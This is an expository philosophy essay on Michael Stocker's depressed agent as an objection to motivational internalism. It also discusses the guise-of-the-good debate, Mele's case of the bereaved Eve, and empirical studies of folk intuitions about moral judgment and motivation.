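# Stocker's depressed agent and the link between judging something good and being moved by it

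## What did Stocker claim, and which view does his depressed agent threaten?

Stocker's depressed agent sees clearly that something would be good to do but feels no pull towards doing it. A woman in a long depression may know that visiting a friend in hospital would please the friend, and that the walk there would do her good as well, and still not get out of her chair. She judges the visit and the walk just as she did a year earlier, when she was well and went. The philosopher Michael Stocker described people of this kind in "Desiring the Bad: An Essay in Moral Psychology" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1979, pp. 738–753). Philosophers have since used the case mainly as an objection to motivational internalism, the view that making a moral (or evaluative) judgment is necessarily linked to being motivated to act on it.

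### Internalism and externalism

An evaluative judgment is a judgment that something is good, right or best, or that it ought to be done. Some evaluative judgments are moral, but a person who concludes that she ought to wear her favourite shirt because it will give her confidence has made a non-moral one. Motivation, in this debate, is a pull towards doing something. A stronger pull can outweigh it, so a person may be motivated to do something and never do it.

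*Ethical Judgment and Motivation* (Faraci and McPherson 2016) uses an example from Michael Smith, whose replies to Stocker became the best known, to show why someone might think that judging something good is necessarily linked to being moved by it. Two people waiting for a charity collector argue over whether to give to famine relief, and one persuades the other that he should. If the collector then arrives and the second man gives nothing, his friend will want an explanation, and only a few will do, such as that he has changed his mind or that his will has failed. If he had merely come to believe that money given to the collector would reach the charity, nobody would be puzzled if he kept his money.

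The most basic theory that fits this expectation is simple internalism, which holds that, necessarily, anyone who judges an act right is at least a little motivated to do it. This claim is very strong in that it covers every possible person and state of mind, but modest in that even the faintest motivation satisfies it. It is therefore compatible with a man who believes he should give, feels some inclination to, and keeps his money for beer. Faraci and McPherson contrast it with a stronger thesis in Allan Gibbard's work, that someone who judges that she ought to do something, and is of one mind about it, will try to do it. They remark that this stronger thesis can look implausible because it leaves no room for weakness of will.

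Motivational externalism denies internalism by holding that a person can judge something good and have no motivation to act on that judgment. Externalists accept that people usually care about doing what they think is right, but they attribute this to desires that most people happen to have. *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* (Swartzer 2015) uses David Brink as the spokesman for this view. Brink describes keeping a burdensome promise because he believes that fairness requires it and he wants to be fair. He thinks that without the desire to be fair, the belief would not motivate him.

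The word "internalism" also names a different view, about reasons, which philosophers associate with Bernard Williams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes it roughly as the view that a person has a reason to do something only if she could be motivated to do it, given the desires and other motivating attitudes she already has. This is a condition on having a reason, whatever the person thinks, whereas motivational internalism is a condition on making a judgment, whether or not the judgment is true. Williams's view bears on whether the woman in the chair has any reason to visit the hospital, while motivational internalism bears on whether she can really think she ought to go if she has no motivation to. Someone could accept either view and reject the other, and the objection from Stocker's agent concerns only the link between judgment and motivation.

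### Why the link matters

Much of the interest in internalism comes from combining it with the Humean theory of motivation, the view that all motivation has its source in desires and that beliefs alone cannot move anyone. Faraci and McPherson explain the theory with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper goes round a grocery with a list, and a detective follows, writing down what the shopper takes. If butter is on both lists but not in the cart, the shopper should fetch some, and the detective should correct his list. Desires work like the shopper's list and beliefs like the detective's. On the Humean view, no state of mind works in both ways, which rules out "besires", supposed single states that are both beliefs and desires.

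Suppose that moral judgments always bring motivation with them, as simple internalism requires, and that beliefs never motivate on their own, as the Humean theory holds. Then it seems that moral judgments cannot be beliefs and must instead be something like desires, a view called non-cognitivism. Cognitivists, who hold that moral judgments are beliefs and can be true or false, can resist this argument in several ways. They can reject the Humean theory, or they can say that everyone who makes moral judgments also has a standing desire to do what is right, though they must then explain why everyone *necessarily* has it. Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, report that the most common response is to deny internalism. To do so, cognitivists need an example of someone who makes a moral judgment without being moved by it, and the depressed agent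 looks like one that almost everybody has met.

### What Stocker was arguing against

Stocker had a broader target than a thesis about moral judgment. In a sentence that Barry (2009), in *Two Dogmas of Moral Psychology*, quotes, he wrote that philosophers overwhelmingly hold "that the good or only the good attracts". He thought this "clearly and simply false", as Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, reports. The phrase packs two claims together:

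- What a person judges good attracts her.
- Only what a person judges good attracts her.

The claim that the good attracts and the claim that only the good attracts are converses, and either could be true alone. A man who no longer wants half of the things he values, but sees everything he does still want as good, would be a counterexample to the first claim but not to the second. Stocker rejected both. He argued against the second, which is close to what philosophers call the guise of the good, by pointing to people who want things they think bad. His evidence that the good may fail to attract is people who are tired or despairing, and this is the half of his paper that bears on internalism.

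Yao says that Stocker's case rests largely on realistic portraits of people, together with a hope that philosophers would open themselves to richer accounts of human psychology. Stocker describes people rather than working out the consequences of a definition of desire. His examples are forceful because readers recognise them, but this method also makes his case depend a good deal on exactly what he describes.

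The passage that later writers cite is on page 744, and Swartzer reproduces it. Stocker lists ways people lose the desire for what is good: tiredness of body or spirit, accidie, physical weakness, general apathy, despair, an inability to concentrate, a feeling of uselessness or futility. Through any of these, he writes, one may feel "less and less motivated to seek what is good". In the states that interest Stocker, the person often "sees all the good to be won or saved" but lacks "the will, interest, desire, or strength". The loss of desire need not be due to there being less good to be had, or to the person believing that there is less. That would be a case of universal *Weltschmerz*, in which the world itself has come to look poor.

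The argument depends mostly on the comparison with *Weltschmerz*. A man who has come to think that nothing is worth doing, and who does nothing, is consistent with internalism even if he is badly wrong about the world, because his judgment and his motivation have declined together. Only someone who loses motivation while still judging the same things good is a counterexample.

Accidie, the least familiar word on Stocker's list, is a similar state, in which a person recognises goods worth pursuing but pursues none of them. Palmer (2014), in *Acedia*, traces the word to the Greek *akēdia*, "a lack of care", and to a malady of early Christian hermits, the "noonday demon", whose signs included lethargy, boredom and an unwillingness to stay in one place. Over time the meaning shifted towards sloth, one of the seven deadly sins. The older sense suits Stocker better, because a slothful person may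 simply enjoy being idle, while a person in accidie need not be enjoying anything.

Accidie differs from akrasia, or weakness of will, though the two are easy to confuse. Akrasia is acting intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best. Tenenbaum (1999), in *The Judgment of a Weak Will*, sets out a tempting account on which the akratic person is most motivated to do something that she does not judge good, all things considered. A smoker who lights up after resolving to stop may still want to stop, but she wants to smoke more. Simple internalism is compatible with her case because it requires only that some motivation accompany the judgment, not that this motivation prevail. In accidie there may be no competing temptation. If the motive to do what the person judges good is missing, it is therefore absent rather than outweighed, which simple internalism rules out.

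Swartzer prints the opening sentence of the quotation as "Lack of [moral] desire is commonplace", but the bracketed word is Swartzer's insertion. Everywhere else in the passage Stocker writes of the good in general, and seeing that something is good is not the same as judging that one ought to do it. It is normal for a healthy person to see that it would be good to know Portuguese and feel no urge to learn it. Faraci and McPherson, who cite page 744 against simple internalism, discuss only judgments of the form "I ought to do this" and expressly set aside judgments such as that pleasure is good. To use Stocker's passage against a thesis about moral judgment, then, one has to add that the goods the person sees include at least one act that she judges morally right, or thinks she ought to do. This is a small addition, since the apathy Stocker describes is general, but he does not make it in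 the words Swartzer quotes.

### The counterexample in premises

With that addition the argument is short.

1. If simple internalism is true, it is impossible for anyone to judge an act right and have no motivation whatever to do it.
2. It is possible for a depressed or despairing person to judge an act right and have no motivation whatever to do it.
3. So simple internalism is false.

Simple internalism is the claim that, necessarily, if she judges the act right, she has some motivation to do it. This means it is impossible for her to judge the act right and have no motivation to do it. Premise 2 is the claim that this is possible, so the two claims cannot both be true.

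A single possible case is therefore enough to refute internalism, and the case need not be common or even actual. A claim about what usually happens would be much harder to refute. "People who think they ought to do something nearly always feel some pull towards it" could be true despite many depressed exceptions. As Faraci and McPherson point out, an internalist also cannot defend a claim of necessity by collecting examples of people whose judgments do move them. Björklund and colleagues note that most parties to the debate have taken internalism to be knowable a priori, through reflection on what a moral judgment is. A case that one can coherently describe is enough to refute a claim of that sort.

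The objection therefore depends on premise 2, and so on whether the patient has been described correctly. An internalist can reply that the patient no longer makes the judgment and is repeating words she once meant, or that she still has some motivation. An internalist can also accept the case and adopt a weaker thesis, as Smith did with his practicality requirement, which holds that anyone who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Externalists have tried to make the description harder to dispute, and the case most often cited alongside Stocker's is Alfred Mele's bereaved woman, Eve.

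Even if premise 2 is true, the depressed agent contradicts only one of two claims that Swartzer distinguishes. The first is that judgment and motivation *always* go together, which the case directly contradicts. The second is that a person's moral outlook is sometimes itself the ultimate source of her motivation to act. The case is compatible with this second claim, since a source of motivation can sometimes fail to supply any. Swartzer thinks, plausibly, that the second claim is enough to revive the argument for non-cognitivism, because ordinary beliefs are not supposed to be independent sources of motivation even some of the time. If so, a cognitivist needs more than Stocker's case to defeat that argument.

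### Less motivated, or not motivated at all?

Premise 2 requires a person with *no* motivation, and the passage on page 744 supports it less clearly than its reputation suggests. "Less and less motivated" describes a decline but not where it ends, and "lessened desire", a line later, is also a comparative. The closing phrase does mention lacking something altogether, but the "or" in "will, interest, desire, or strength" allows that the person lacks only strength. A patient too weak to stand may want to visit her friend as much as she ever did. Only the opening sentence, about a lack of desire, plainly fits premise 2, and the illustrations that follow are mostly a matter of degree.

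In an invented example, Anna judges that she ought to visit a friend who is recovering from an operation. The strength of her judgment, meaning how sure she is and how much she thinks the visit matters, stays at 8 out of 10 for three months while she sinks into a depression. On the same scale, her motivation to go falls from 8 in March to 1 in April and 0 in May. Her case distinguishes two versions of internalism. One requires motivation in proportion to the judgment, while simple internalism requires only some motivation.

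| Month | Judgment | Motivation | Motivation in proportion to the judgment | At least some motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 8 | 8 | holds | holds |
| April | 8 | 1 | fails | holds |
| May | 8 | 0 | fails | fails |

The April case is enough to refute the proportional version of internalism, but only the May case counts against the simple version. Björklund and colleagues report that Nick Zangwill has used cases of reduced motivation to argue against the idea that moral motivation must match a person's degree of moral belief. Stocker's text probably also fits the April case best. He insists that a person who desires something less need not see less good in it, which is most naturally an objection to the view that desire rises and falls with the good a person sees. Few internalists hold a view that exact, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that philosophers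 writing on moral motivation generally take no position on how strong it has to be.

If Anna had a different illness that left her motivation at 8 but took away the use of her legs, she would stay at home. Both versions of internalism would still hold, because neither is a claim about what people manage to do.

April and May can look exactly alike, which is awkward for the externalist. Anna does not visit her friend in either month, because her motivation of 1 in April is too weak to overcome the effort of getting dressed and her motivation in May is 0. An observer therefore cannot tell from her behaviour which month it is. Faraci and McPherson report an internalist reply, which they credit to Stephen Finlay, that the depressed person may keep a motivation too weak for her to notice. Stocker's wording leaves room for this, because he writes of what one may "feel". Swartzer considers a similar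 defence of the Humean theory, on which someone whose motivation is too slight to be likely to produce action might easily think she has none. Swartzer argues that if Humeans may use this defence, internalists may too. If people can make that mistake, Anna's sincere report in May that she has no desire to go is evidence that her motivation is 0, but it does not rule out a 1.

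## Can people want something because it is bad?

Stocker's other examples are people who want things in which they see nothing good. These examples count against the guise of the good, the thesis that people desire things, or act intentionally, only if they see something good in what they want or do. Internalism is the converse claim, that judging something good motivates people. Someone who felt drawn to everything she judged good, and also to a few things she saw no good in, would therefore be a counterexample to the guise of the good but not to internalism.

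Tenenbaum (2013) points out in *Guise of the Good* that the two theses also concern different judgments. Internalism, in its usual form, is about what a person judges morally right, while the guise of the good is about good of any kind. An amoralist who feels no pull towards what he thinks right may still want only what seems good to him, such as money or a quiet life.

### Three ways of wanting something bad

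In Barry's formulation, the thesis is that a person can want something only if she thinks it is good in some respect. Kant called the thesis an "old formula of the schools", and versions of it go back to Plato. "Good" cannot mean morally good, because a person can want to steal without thinking it morally good. It also cannot mean only that the person aims at the thing, since that would make the thesis trivial. "Thinks" is deliberately loose, and covers cases in which something seems good to a person who does not believe that it is.

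By his own standard, Stocker needed clear cases in which an act attracts someone because she believes it is bad, or despite that belief, and not because of any good she believes it would involve or bring about (p. 741, quoted by Barry). He looked for such cases in destructive moods. Yao describes a person in a foul or desperate mood who wants to destroy something precious to himself or others, and who picks his target because destroying it strikes him as bad.

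Barry distinguishes several things that "desiring the bad" might mean. In an invented example, Daniel has quarreled bitterly with his family and wants to burn the letters his father left him. He might think that burning them would be bad on the whole but would bring him some relief. This is compatible with the guise of the good, because relief is a good he sees in the act. Alternatively, he might see nothing good in it, not even relief, and still want to burn them. Or he might want to burn them *because* it would be a loss, in which case he would no longer want to if he learned that they were worthless copies.

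Barry argues that Stocker's argument does not require Daniel to want the loss because it is a loss. If Daniel wants to burn the letters and sees no good in doing so, the guise of the good is already false. Barry prefers not to rely on the more perverse desire, because it may be incoherent. On some accounts, wanting something for a reason means seeing a consideration in its favour, and it is hard to see how a thing's badness could count in its favour.

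### The exhausted mother

In "Free Agency" (1975), Gary Watson describes a mother, worn out by a baby that will not stop crying, who suddenly wants to drown the child while bathing it. She does not value drowning the child even for a moment, and the thought disturbs her as she has it. If wanting something were the same as believing it good, she would have to believe that drowning her baby would be good.

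One could say that Watson's mother believes only that relief from the crying would be good, which would make her like Daniel when he burns the letters. Hawkins (2008), in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, replies that this misdescribes what she wants. Some mothers in her position no doubt want quiet, but she is tempted by the drowning itself. One could also say that she believes both that drowning the baby would be good and that it would be bad, but then she would be contradicting herself, when she is only tempted.

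Hawkins concludes that desire presents its object as good without being a belief that it is good. Tenenbaum compares such desires to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length. Hawkins thinks the comparison with perception is still too intellectual, because seeing something *as good* seems to require the concept of goodness, and toddlers want things before they have that concept.

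Hawkins's alternative is modelled on work on infants by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez. Infants show surprise when one solid object seems to pass through another, well before they can reason about physical objects, and Bermúdez suggests that this early way of organising what they see persists in adults. Hawkins proposes that feeling has a similar early structure. A small child has a primitive sense that a response fits an object, for example that drinking fits the juice in front of her, and this sense is her first experience of a reason. She acquires the concept of goodness later, when adults call things like broccoli good and she feels no such fit. An adult can still feel that an option is the thing to do while judging that it is not, as the mother at the bath does.

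Hawkins admits that the main evidence for this account is that it matches how desire feels, and that it needs more empirical work. It is also narrower than the traditional thesis, since it covers desires that come over people and takes no position on whether all intentional action aims at some apparent good. Within those limits, it deals well with Watson's case. The mother wants what she believes is bad, as Stocker said people do, but drowning the child still seems good to her in a thin sense.

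### The man who smashes crockery

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, offers a harder case. A man in despair after a profound disappointment stays at home with the shades drawn, refuses invitations and smashes some crockery. He does this because it seems an utterly worthless thing to do, and he would avoid it if it began to seem good, even good for someone in despair. He isn't trying to feel better, which strikes him as a ludicrous aim. He is like Daniel when Daniel wants the letters gone because burning them would be a loss.

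Velleman thinks people can want something because it is bad, since desire does not aim at the good in the way belief aims at the truth. A person who daydreams that she has won a prize treats it as true in imagination, but she does not judge it to be true, because she does not adjust the daydream to the evidence. Belief is constrained by evidence, which is why nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am." If desire were constrained by goodness in the same way, nobody could want something under the description "worthless". Velleman suggests that desire is constrained only by what seems attainable. People can wish for the impossible and hope for things that have already happened, but they cannot desire either.

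A defender of the guise of the good will probably look for some hidden attraction in the smashing. Elizabeth Anscombe did this for Milton's Satan, who says "Evil be thou my Good." She suggested that Satan might condemn good as slavish and inglorious, and see his own unbroken liberty as the good of pursuing evil. Velleman objects that this makes him "a rather sappy Satan" who loves liberty and glory like anyone else. *Demonic despair under the guise of the good* (Fremstedal 2019) sets Anscombe and Kierkegaard against Velleman on this point.

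However, Velleman's example conflicts less with Hawkins's account than it appears to. Velleman insists that the man still cares about doing what makes sense, and that in his mood this means doing something bad. Alex Gregory observes that Velleman seems to accept a "guise of reasons" here, on which people want only what they believe they have reason to do. Hawkins analyses goodness in terms of reasons, so an act's seeming to make sense is the same as its seeming good. On that analysis, the man sees some good in smashing crockery. Velleman separates reasons from goodness and holds that the man sees no good in it. Much of the disagreement about this case therefore depends on what "good" means, and examining the man's state of mind more closely would not settle it.

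As evidence that this kind of despair is real, Barry cites the psychiatric definition of a major depressive episode, which includes a loss of interest or pleasure in nearly all activities. This is good evidence that people stop being drawn to things they used to value, but much weaker evidence that they start being drawn to things *because* those things are worthless, as the crockery-smasher is.

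### Wanting a saucer of mud

Anscombe thought people could not want just any attainable thing for no reason. If she was right, desire depends on more than what is attainable. She imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, says he does not want it for anything, he just wants it. In another of her examples, a man hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof and says he has no particular reason. Anscombe thought we could not understand such people unless we found something about the mud or the books that struck them as desirable. Later philosophers have drawn an argument from these examples, which Barry reconstructs as follows. To explain an intentional action by the person's reasons is to make it intelligible, and we can do that only by finding some good that the person saw in it.

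Tenenbaum, who defends the guise of the good, questions the example of wanting a saucer of mud. A saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs, so perhaps it is the wrong kind of thing to want, just as it is the wrong kind of thing to believe. But wanting *to eat* a saucer of mud is wanting an action, and as Yao notes, a man who says he wants that is no easier to understand.

Barry accepts that intentional actions must be intelligible but denies that the agent must see some good in them. He argues that we understand a choice if we can imagine making it ourselves in the other person's circumstances, with her beliefs and feelings. His main example is a real patient, a fourteen-year-old in treatment for depression and anorexia who deliberately hurt herself and hid it from her parents. Barry thinks we can imagine making her choice without supposing that she saw any good in it. But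 she said that her parents finding out "would defeat the whole purpose", so she had a purpose, and she may well have seen some good in achieving it. Barry can rightly reply that having a purpose is not the same as thinking it good, but the example doesn't settle whether she thought hers was good.

Other defenders say that such examples do not count against the guise of the good. Boyle and Lavin (2009), in *Goodness and Desire*, start from the fact that we can ask a person why she wants something and expect her to give considerations in its favour, not a "psycho-history" of the desire. They take the thesis to describe the form of human action, meaning the role that a notion of goodness must play in setting any end. They do not take it to limit what people can want. On this reading, someone who does something cruel has either mistaken its qualities or found some good in it, perhaps a display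 of power. A review of the 2010 collection *Desire, Practical Reason, and the Good* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that several contributors likewise regard the thesis as a conceptual claim, not a psychological one that examples could refute.

Calling the thesis conceptual does not protect it from counterexamples, though. If the thesis is that people necessarily want only what seems good to them, a single possible person like Velleman's crockery-smasher refutes it, just as a single possible depressed agent refutes simple internalism. The formal reading helps only if it gives us grounds for saying that Velleman has misdescribed the example.

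Yao objects that a purely formal thesis cannot explain what is wrong with wanting the mud. Suppose the man says he regards having a saucer of mud as good in itself. He has met the formal requirement, but his desire is as baffling as before. To make sense of him, we need a good that a human being could plausibly care about, and this limits what people can want. Defenders therefore cannot keep the thesis formal and also use it to separate intelligible desires from unintelligible ones.

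Yao then suggests that the limit is what human beings find naturally attractive, rather than goodness. If someone wants a thing "because it's so shiny", we understand her without supposing that she thinks shininess is good. The same is true of more refined attractions. A person can learn to tell real charm from flattery, and become more discerning in her attraction to it, without thinking that charm is good. Yao calls things that lack this natural attraction "adesirable", such as drinking paint, counting blades of grass endlessly and rubbing one's face along the northeast sides of buildings. We might resent or admire a person for wanting something attractive, even something terrible, but we tend to treat or manage a person who wants something adesirable.

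This accounts for Anscombe's examples at least as well as the guise of the good does, and it also allows people to want things they see no good in. Barry mentions an ascetic monk who grants that sex is pleasurable but thinks such pleasure is not good at all. On Yao's view, he can want it without any hidden approval. A defender of the guise of the good can still say that being attracted to something is the same as its seeming good. Yao replies that this claim needs a theory connecting attraction and goodness, which few defenders have provided. But Yao offers no theory of attractiveness either, so it is hard to say whether worthlessness itself could attract anyone, as it attracts Velleman's man.

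Tenenbaum thinks that trading examples ends in stalemate, and that each side needs arguments of principle. Kieran Setiya has offered one against the guise of the good, using Augustine's recollection of stealing pears because it was forbidden. It could be true that Augustine stole them for that reason and also true that being forbidden did nothing to make the theft good. Setiya asks why Augustine could not have believed both of these things as he stole. Tenenbaum answers that two claims can be compatible even though nobody could believe both at once, as with "it is raining and I don't believe that it is raining". This blocks Setiya's inference from what could be true to what Augustine could have believed, but it does not show that Augustine could not have believed both. The debate has changed little since, and Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*,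 still lists Stocker, Velleman, Setiya and Rosalind Hursthouse as the critics to answer.

### The despairing man and the depressed agent

Velleman's man is not clearly a counterexample to internalism as well, although he has given up on every worthy endeavour. He thinks that all attempts at constructive action are absurd. If he no longer judges any of them worth making, his judgment has declined along with his motivation, as in the *Weltschmerz* that Stocker set aside. We can't infer from his taste for smashing plates whether he still thinks he ought to answer his invitations.

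Even a successful defence of the guise of the good would not rule out the depressed agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that Dennis Stampe, who holds that to desire something is for it to appear good, thinks a person can consistently believe that something is good although it does not appear good to her. The woman in the chair could be sure that visiting her friend would be good but unable to feel that it would. Tenenbaum mentions a more radical version of the guise of the good, which adds that every evaluative judgment motivates. The woman's case conflicts only with this added claim.

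## Does a depressed person really keep the judgment and lose all motivation?

In a case Alfred Mele developed in the mid-1990s, Eve has helped her ailing uncle for years because she believes she is morally required to. Then her husband and children die in a plane crash, and she becomes clinically depressed. She still believes she ought to help her uncle, but she has no motivation at all to do so. The case includes two things that Stocker's passage lacks, a judgment about moral duty and a complete loss of motivation. In the passage that Overton (1997) quotes, Mele adds that Eve is "neither amoral nor wicked", so bad character cannot explain why she does nothing.

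### Mele's planets

Mele also imagined a planet where psychologists could check such a case. As Smith (1997) describes it, most adults there have a lasting general desire to do what morality requires, and they would not try to do what it requires without that desire. A woman who believes she is required to do something goes through a trauma, becomes deeply depressed and reports that she is no longer moved to do it. Psychologists give her lie-detector tests, brain scans and behavioural tests, which all suggest that she has the belief but no desire at all to act on it.

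Mele stipulates tests that rule out the possibility that the woman's motivation is just too faint to notice, but a more basic disagreement remains. Psychologists need to know what a moral belief is before they can test for one, and a committed internalist will say that if the woman really has no desire, whatever the scans found was not a moral belief. Mele's planet example is therefore less evidence than a challenge to internalists to say what is incoherent in the description.

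Smith reports that Mele considers three attempts to do this and rejects them all. One appeals to moral experience, claiming that to believe you are required to do something is to see a reason to do it, and that nobody can see a reason and be indifferent. But Eve is offered as an example of such a person, so this objection just denies the case. Another is that separating moral belief from conduct would leave morality with no influence on what people do. Mele (1997) replies that moral beliefs can guide action with the help of a general desire to do what one ought. He imagines a planet Y whose inhabitants inherit this desire, which emerges when they reach "the age of reason". Morality has plenty of influence on what they do, although moral beliefs alone would not move anyone.

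The remaining objection is that Eve no longer understands what "morally required" means. This seems unlikely, since she used the words competently until the crash. In *Weakness of will and motivational internalism* (2016), even Milevski, who defends internalism, finds no clinical evidence that depressed people lose their competence with moral concepts.

Mele also used the case against his opponents. Listlessness could presumably stop any belief about one's duties from motivating the person who holds it. If a belief counts as a moral belief only when nobody could hold it without being motivated by it, then no belief about one's duties would count. In Mele's words, quoted by Overton, there would be "a very real chance" that nobody has ever believed themselves morally required to do anything.

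An internalist can avoid this conclusion by saying that Eve's belief was a moral belief while it moved her and stopped being one after the crash. Similarly, all bachelors are necessarily unmarried, but any bachelor could marry and stop being a bachelor. Overton describes this way of talking about Eve's belief as sensible but not compulsory. It makes the dispute partly about what to call her present state.

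### Has the judgment gone?

R. M. Hare suggested how a person might still call an act right without judging it to be right. As Milevski explains Hare's account, people sometimes use "right" in an "inverted commas" sense, to say that other people judge an act to be right. A tourist who says it is "wrong" to eat with the left hand may be reporting a local rule that he does not accept.

If Eve is speaking in this way, she should withdraw her judgment if she learns that most people think a niece owes a sick uncle nothing. The reading works worst for people with unusual moral views. A vegetarian in a town of meat-eaters may still think that eating meat is wrong when she is too depressed to care what she eats. She cannot be reporting what her neighbours think. She could be reporting what she used to think, but then it would be surprising if she kept forming new moral judgments.

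Overton suggests that listless people can keep their moral beliefs and draw consequences from general principles, but can no longer reach new moral judgments by intuition. The only evidence is a reluctance to ask such people for help with a moral problem, which Overton expects readers to share. Depressed people are also prone to guilt, often about new and trivial failings, which suggests that they still make moral judgments, though harsh ones. On Overton's account, Eve can still have the belief with no motivation. Internalism holds only for forming a judgment, and Mele replied that he had no quarrel with this account.

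Tenenbaum (2007), in *Evaluation without Motivation?*, gives a different account of what changes. He grants that accidie is hard to reconcile with the guise of the good, since it is implausible that someone in accidie finds "staying put" attractive. His solution uses a relation he calls conditioning. A state of affairs conditions a point of view if what looks good from it should count in one's overall conception of the good only when that state of affairs holds.

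A runner might think a medal worth having only if the race was fair. When she learns that someone fixed the race, she can still see what makes medals attractive, but she no longer thinks this one worth having. According to Tenenbaum, a person in accidie places a similar condition on certain ways of seeing things as good. Eve might see helping her uncle as part of a family life that ended with the crash. Helping him would still look good to her, but it would no longer count in her view of what is worth doing.

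On this account, Eve's motivation would return if she stopped treating the good of helping him as conditional. The account fits bereavement well, but it is less convincing for people on Stocker's list who are merely tired or unable to concentrate, since it isn't obvious what condition they think has failed. It also seems to alter Mele's case, in which Eve believes that she *is* required to help. Someone who leaves that good out of her overall view may no longer believe this.

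We need evidence that Eve still makes the judgment. Tenenbaum points out in *Akrasia and Irrationality* that sincere assent is weak evidence, because people can be self-deceived or confused, or can change their minds. He thinks we sometimes have better evidence, as when a divorce lawyer who has often resisted gossiping about a client gives in at a party and regrets it at once. If she had briefly changed her mind, she would have dropped a well-grounded judgment for reasons she could tell were bad, then returned to it with no new information. It is simpler to say she acted against her judgment.

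Tenenbaum thinks much of this argument should apply to accidie too, and Eve's judgment is also well grounded and long held. But the lawyer immediately regrets what she did, while Eve's depression could last for months, which leaves more room for a real change of mind.

### Is some motivation left?

Others accept that Eve makes the judgment but say she must still have some motivation. Finlay suggested that it may be too weak for her to notice. Cholbi (2011), in *Depression, listlessness, and moral motivation*, suggests that something else may outweigh it, such as a belief that nothing she does will have any effect.

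If so, Eve should act once acting is easy enough and she believes it will help. Suppose one button on the arm of her chair would send a nurse to her uncle and another would do nothing. If she has to press one of them, even a trace of motivation should lead her to choose the first. If she is indifferent between them, an internalist can still say that her despair is masking a motive, but his claim predicts less the more often he has to say this.

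Milevski defends simple internalism, which he calls unconditional internalism, by arguing that it is hard to show that motivation is absent. He argues that merely asserting that people like Eve exist begs the question, because it restates externalism. Externalists need at least one clear case of a person who is competent with moral concepts, judges sincerely and *completely* lacks the motivation to act on the judgment. He finds no reason to doubt depressed people's competence or sincerity, but he thinks no available method can establish a complete lack of motivation. People's reports about their own motives are unreliable. Psychologists otherwise measure motivation by how fast, how hard and how persistently people act, which is little help with someone who does not act at all.

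This is a good reason to doubt that anyone has identified a real Eve, but a poor reason to think there are none, because internalists have no way to show that a trace of motivation always remains. Milevski thinks internalism has some initial support because it is very hard to imagine a "clear-headed and psychologically healthy person" who sincerely judges an option best and is entirely unmoved. But Eve is not psychologically healthy, so this supports only a link between judgment and motivation in healthy people, which is a weaker thesis than his.

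Philosophers of well-being have also asked whether depressed people can lack desires altogether. Tully raises this possibility in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires* as a problem for theories on which a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are satisfied. Yu (2025) replies in *Well‑Being, Depression, and Desire* that the problem arises only in "affectless" depression, in which a person has no affective experiences. A grieving widow is not obviously in that state. *Depression and Motivation* argues that philosophers rely too heavily on psychological states to explain why depressed people do not act, and it gives a central place to changes in bodily feelings and capacities. If this is right, asking whether Eve's desire is faint or absent may miss part of what has happened to her.

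### Does the case have to be real?

Cholbi argues that listlessness is a credible counterexample to internalism only if clinical depression actually causes it, so a hypothetical case is not enough. Drawing on empirical evidence, he argues that to the extent that depressed people are listless, they are abnormally so only about prudential judgments, which concern their own happiness and well-being. He finds no such abnormality in how they respond to their moral judgments, and he concludes that they are not a counterexample to internalism.

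If Cholbi is right, the depression of Stocker's woman in the chair should weaken her motivation to walk to the hospital for her own sake, but not her motivation to do what she thinks she owes her friend. This prediction fits poorly with the diagnostic criterion Barry cites, a loss of interest or pleasure in nearly all activities, because the criterion makes no exception for activities that benefit other people. But a person can do her duty without interest or pleasure, so the criterion does not refute Cholbi.

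A finding about depressed people in general also cannot rule out individual exceptions. Suppose researchers could score moral motivation from 0 to 10, and a hundred depressed patients and a hundred healthy people both averaged 7. One of the patients could still make a moral judgment and score 0, which simple internalism implies is impossible.

Even if Cholbi's finding holds for every patient, it protects only internalism about moral judgments. Milevski's version covers judgments about the best option available, which can include judging that it would be best to get some exercise. If depressed people are abnormally listless about their own well-being, Cholbi's evidence counts against this broader version. Milevski can reply that they keep a little prudential motivation, but he would need a separate argument to show that they do.

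Cholbi's demand for an actual case is harder to defend. Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, reply that the internalism at issue is a conceptual claim, so it does not matter whether depression removes moral motivation. Cholbi's demand makes more sense as a point about evidence. The depressed agent is persuasive partly because readers think they have met such people. If real depression leaves moral motivation intact, readers have less reason to trust their sense that the case is possible, though it may still be.

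Milevski himself describes how an actual case can overturn a supposed conceptual truth. Some philosophers held that pain is unpleasant by definition. But people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by damage to the brain's posterior insula, feel pain and are indifferent to it. They typically smile or laugh during pain tests. These patients showed that pain need not be unpleasant, though that was true even before anyone had described them.

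Adina Roskies has proposed patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, as a similar counterexample to internalism. She argues that they reason normally about morality but are unmoved by their conclusions. Milevski objects that the tests of their moral judgment used only hypothetical questions about other people. He adds that the damage appears to impair decision-making in general rather than moral motivation in particular.

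### What non-philosophers say

Many philosophers already hold a theory that Eve's case would confirm or refute, so they may be poor judges of whether the case is coherent. Strandberg and Björklund put similar cases to 176 volunteers, almost all of them students. In each of the main scenarios, a woman watches a television programme about a famine in Sudan and is not motivated "at all, not to any extent" to give money. The researchers asked whether it was possible that she thinks she is morally required to give some.

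When the scenario described her as deeply depressed, 79% said yes, and when it described her as apathetic, 60% did. But 79% also said yes when she was mentally healthy, and 76% did when the scenario didn't mention her mental health. A majority said no only when she was a psychopath, in which case 42% said yes. Most participants evidently did not think she had to be depressed to make the judgment without being motivated.

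In *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues suggest that these scenarios may leave room for a little motivation, despite their wording. They also point out that "could" can mean "for all we know", so a participant might say no because the judgment seems unlikely rather than impossible. This later paper, which Strandberg and Björklund co-wrote, instead asked what the woman actually understands or believes.

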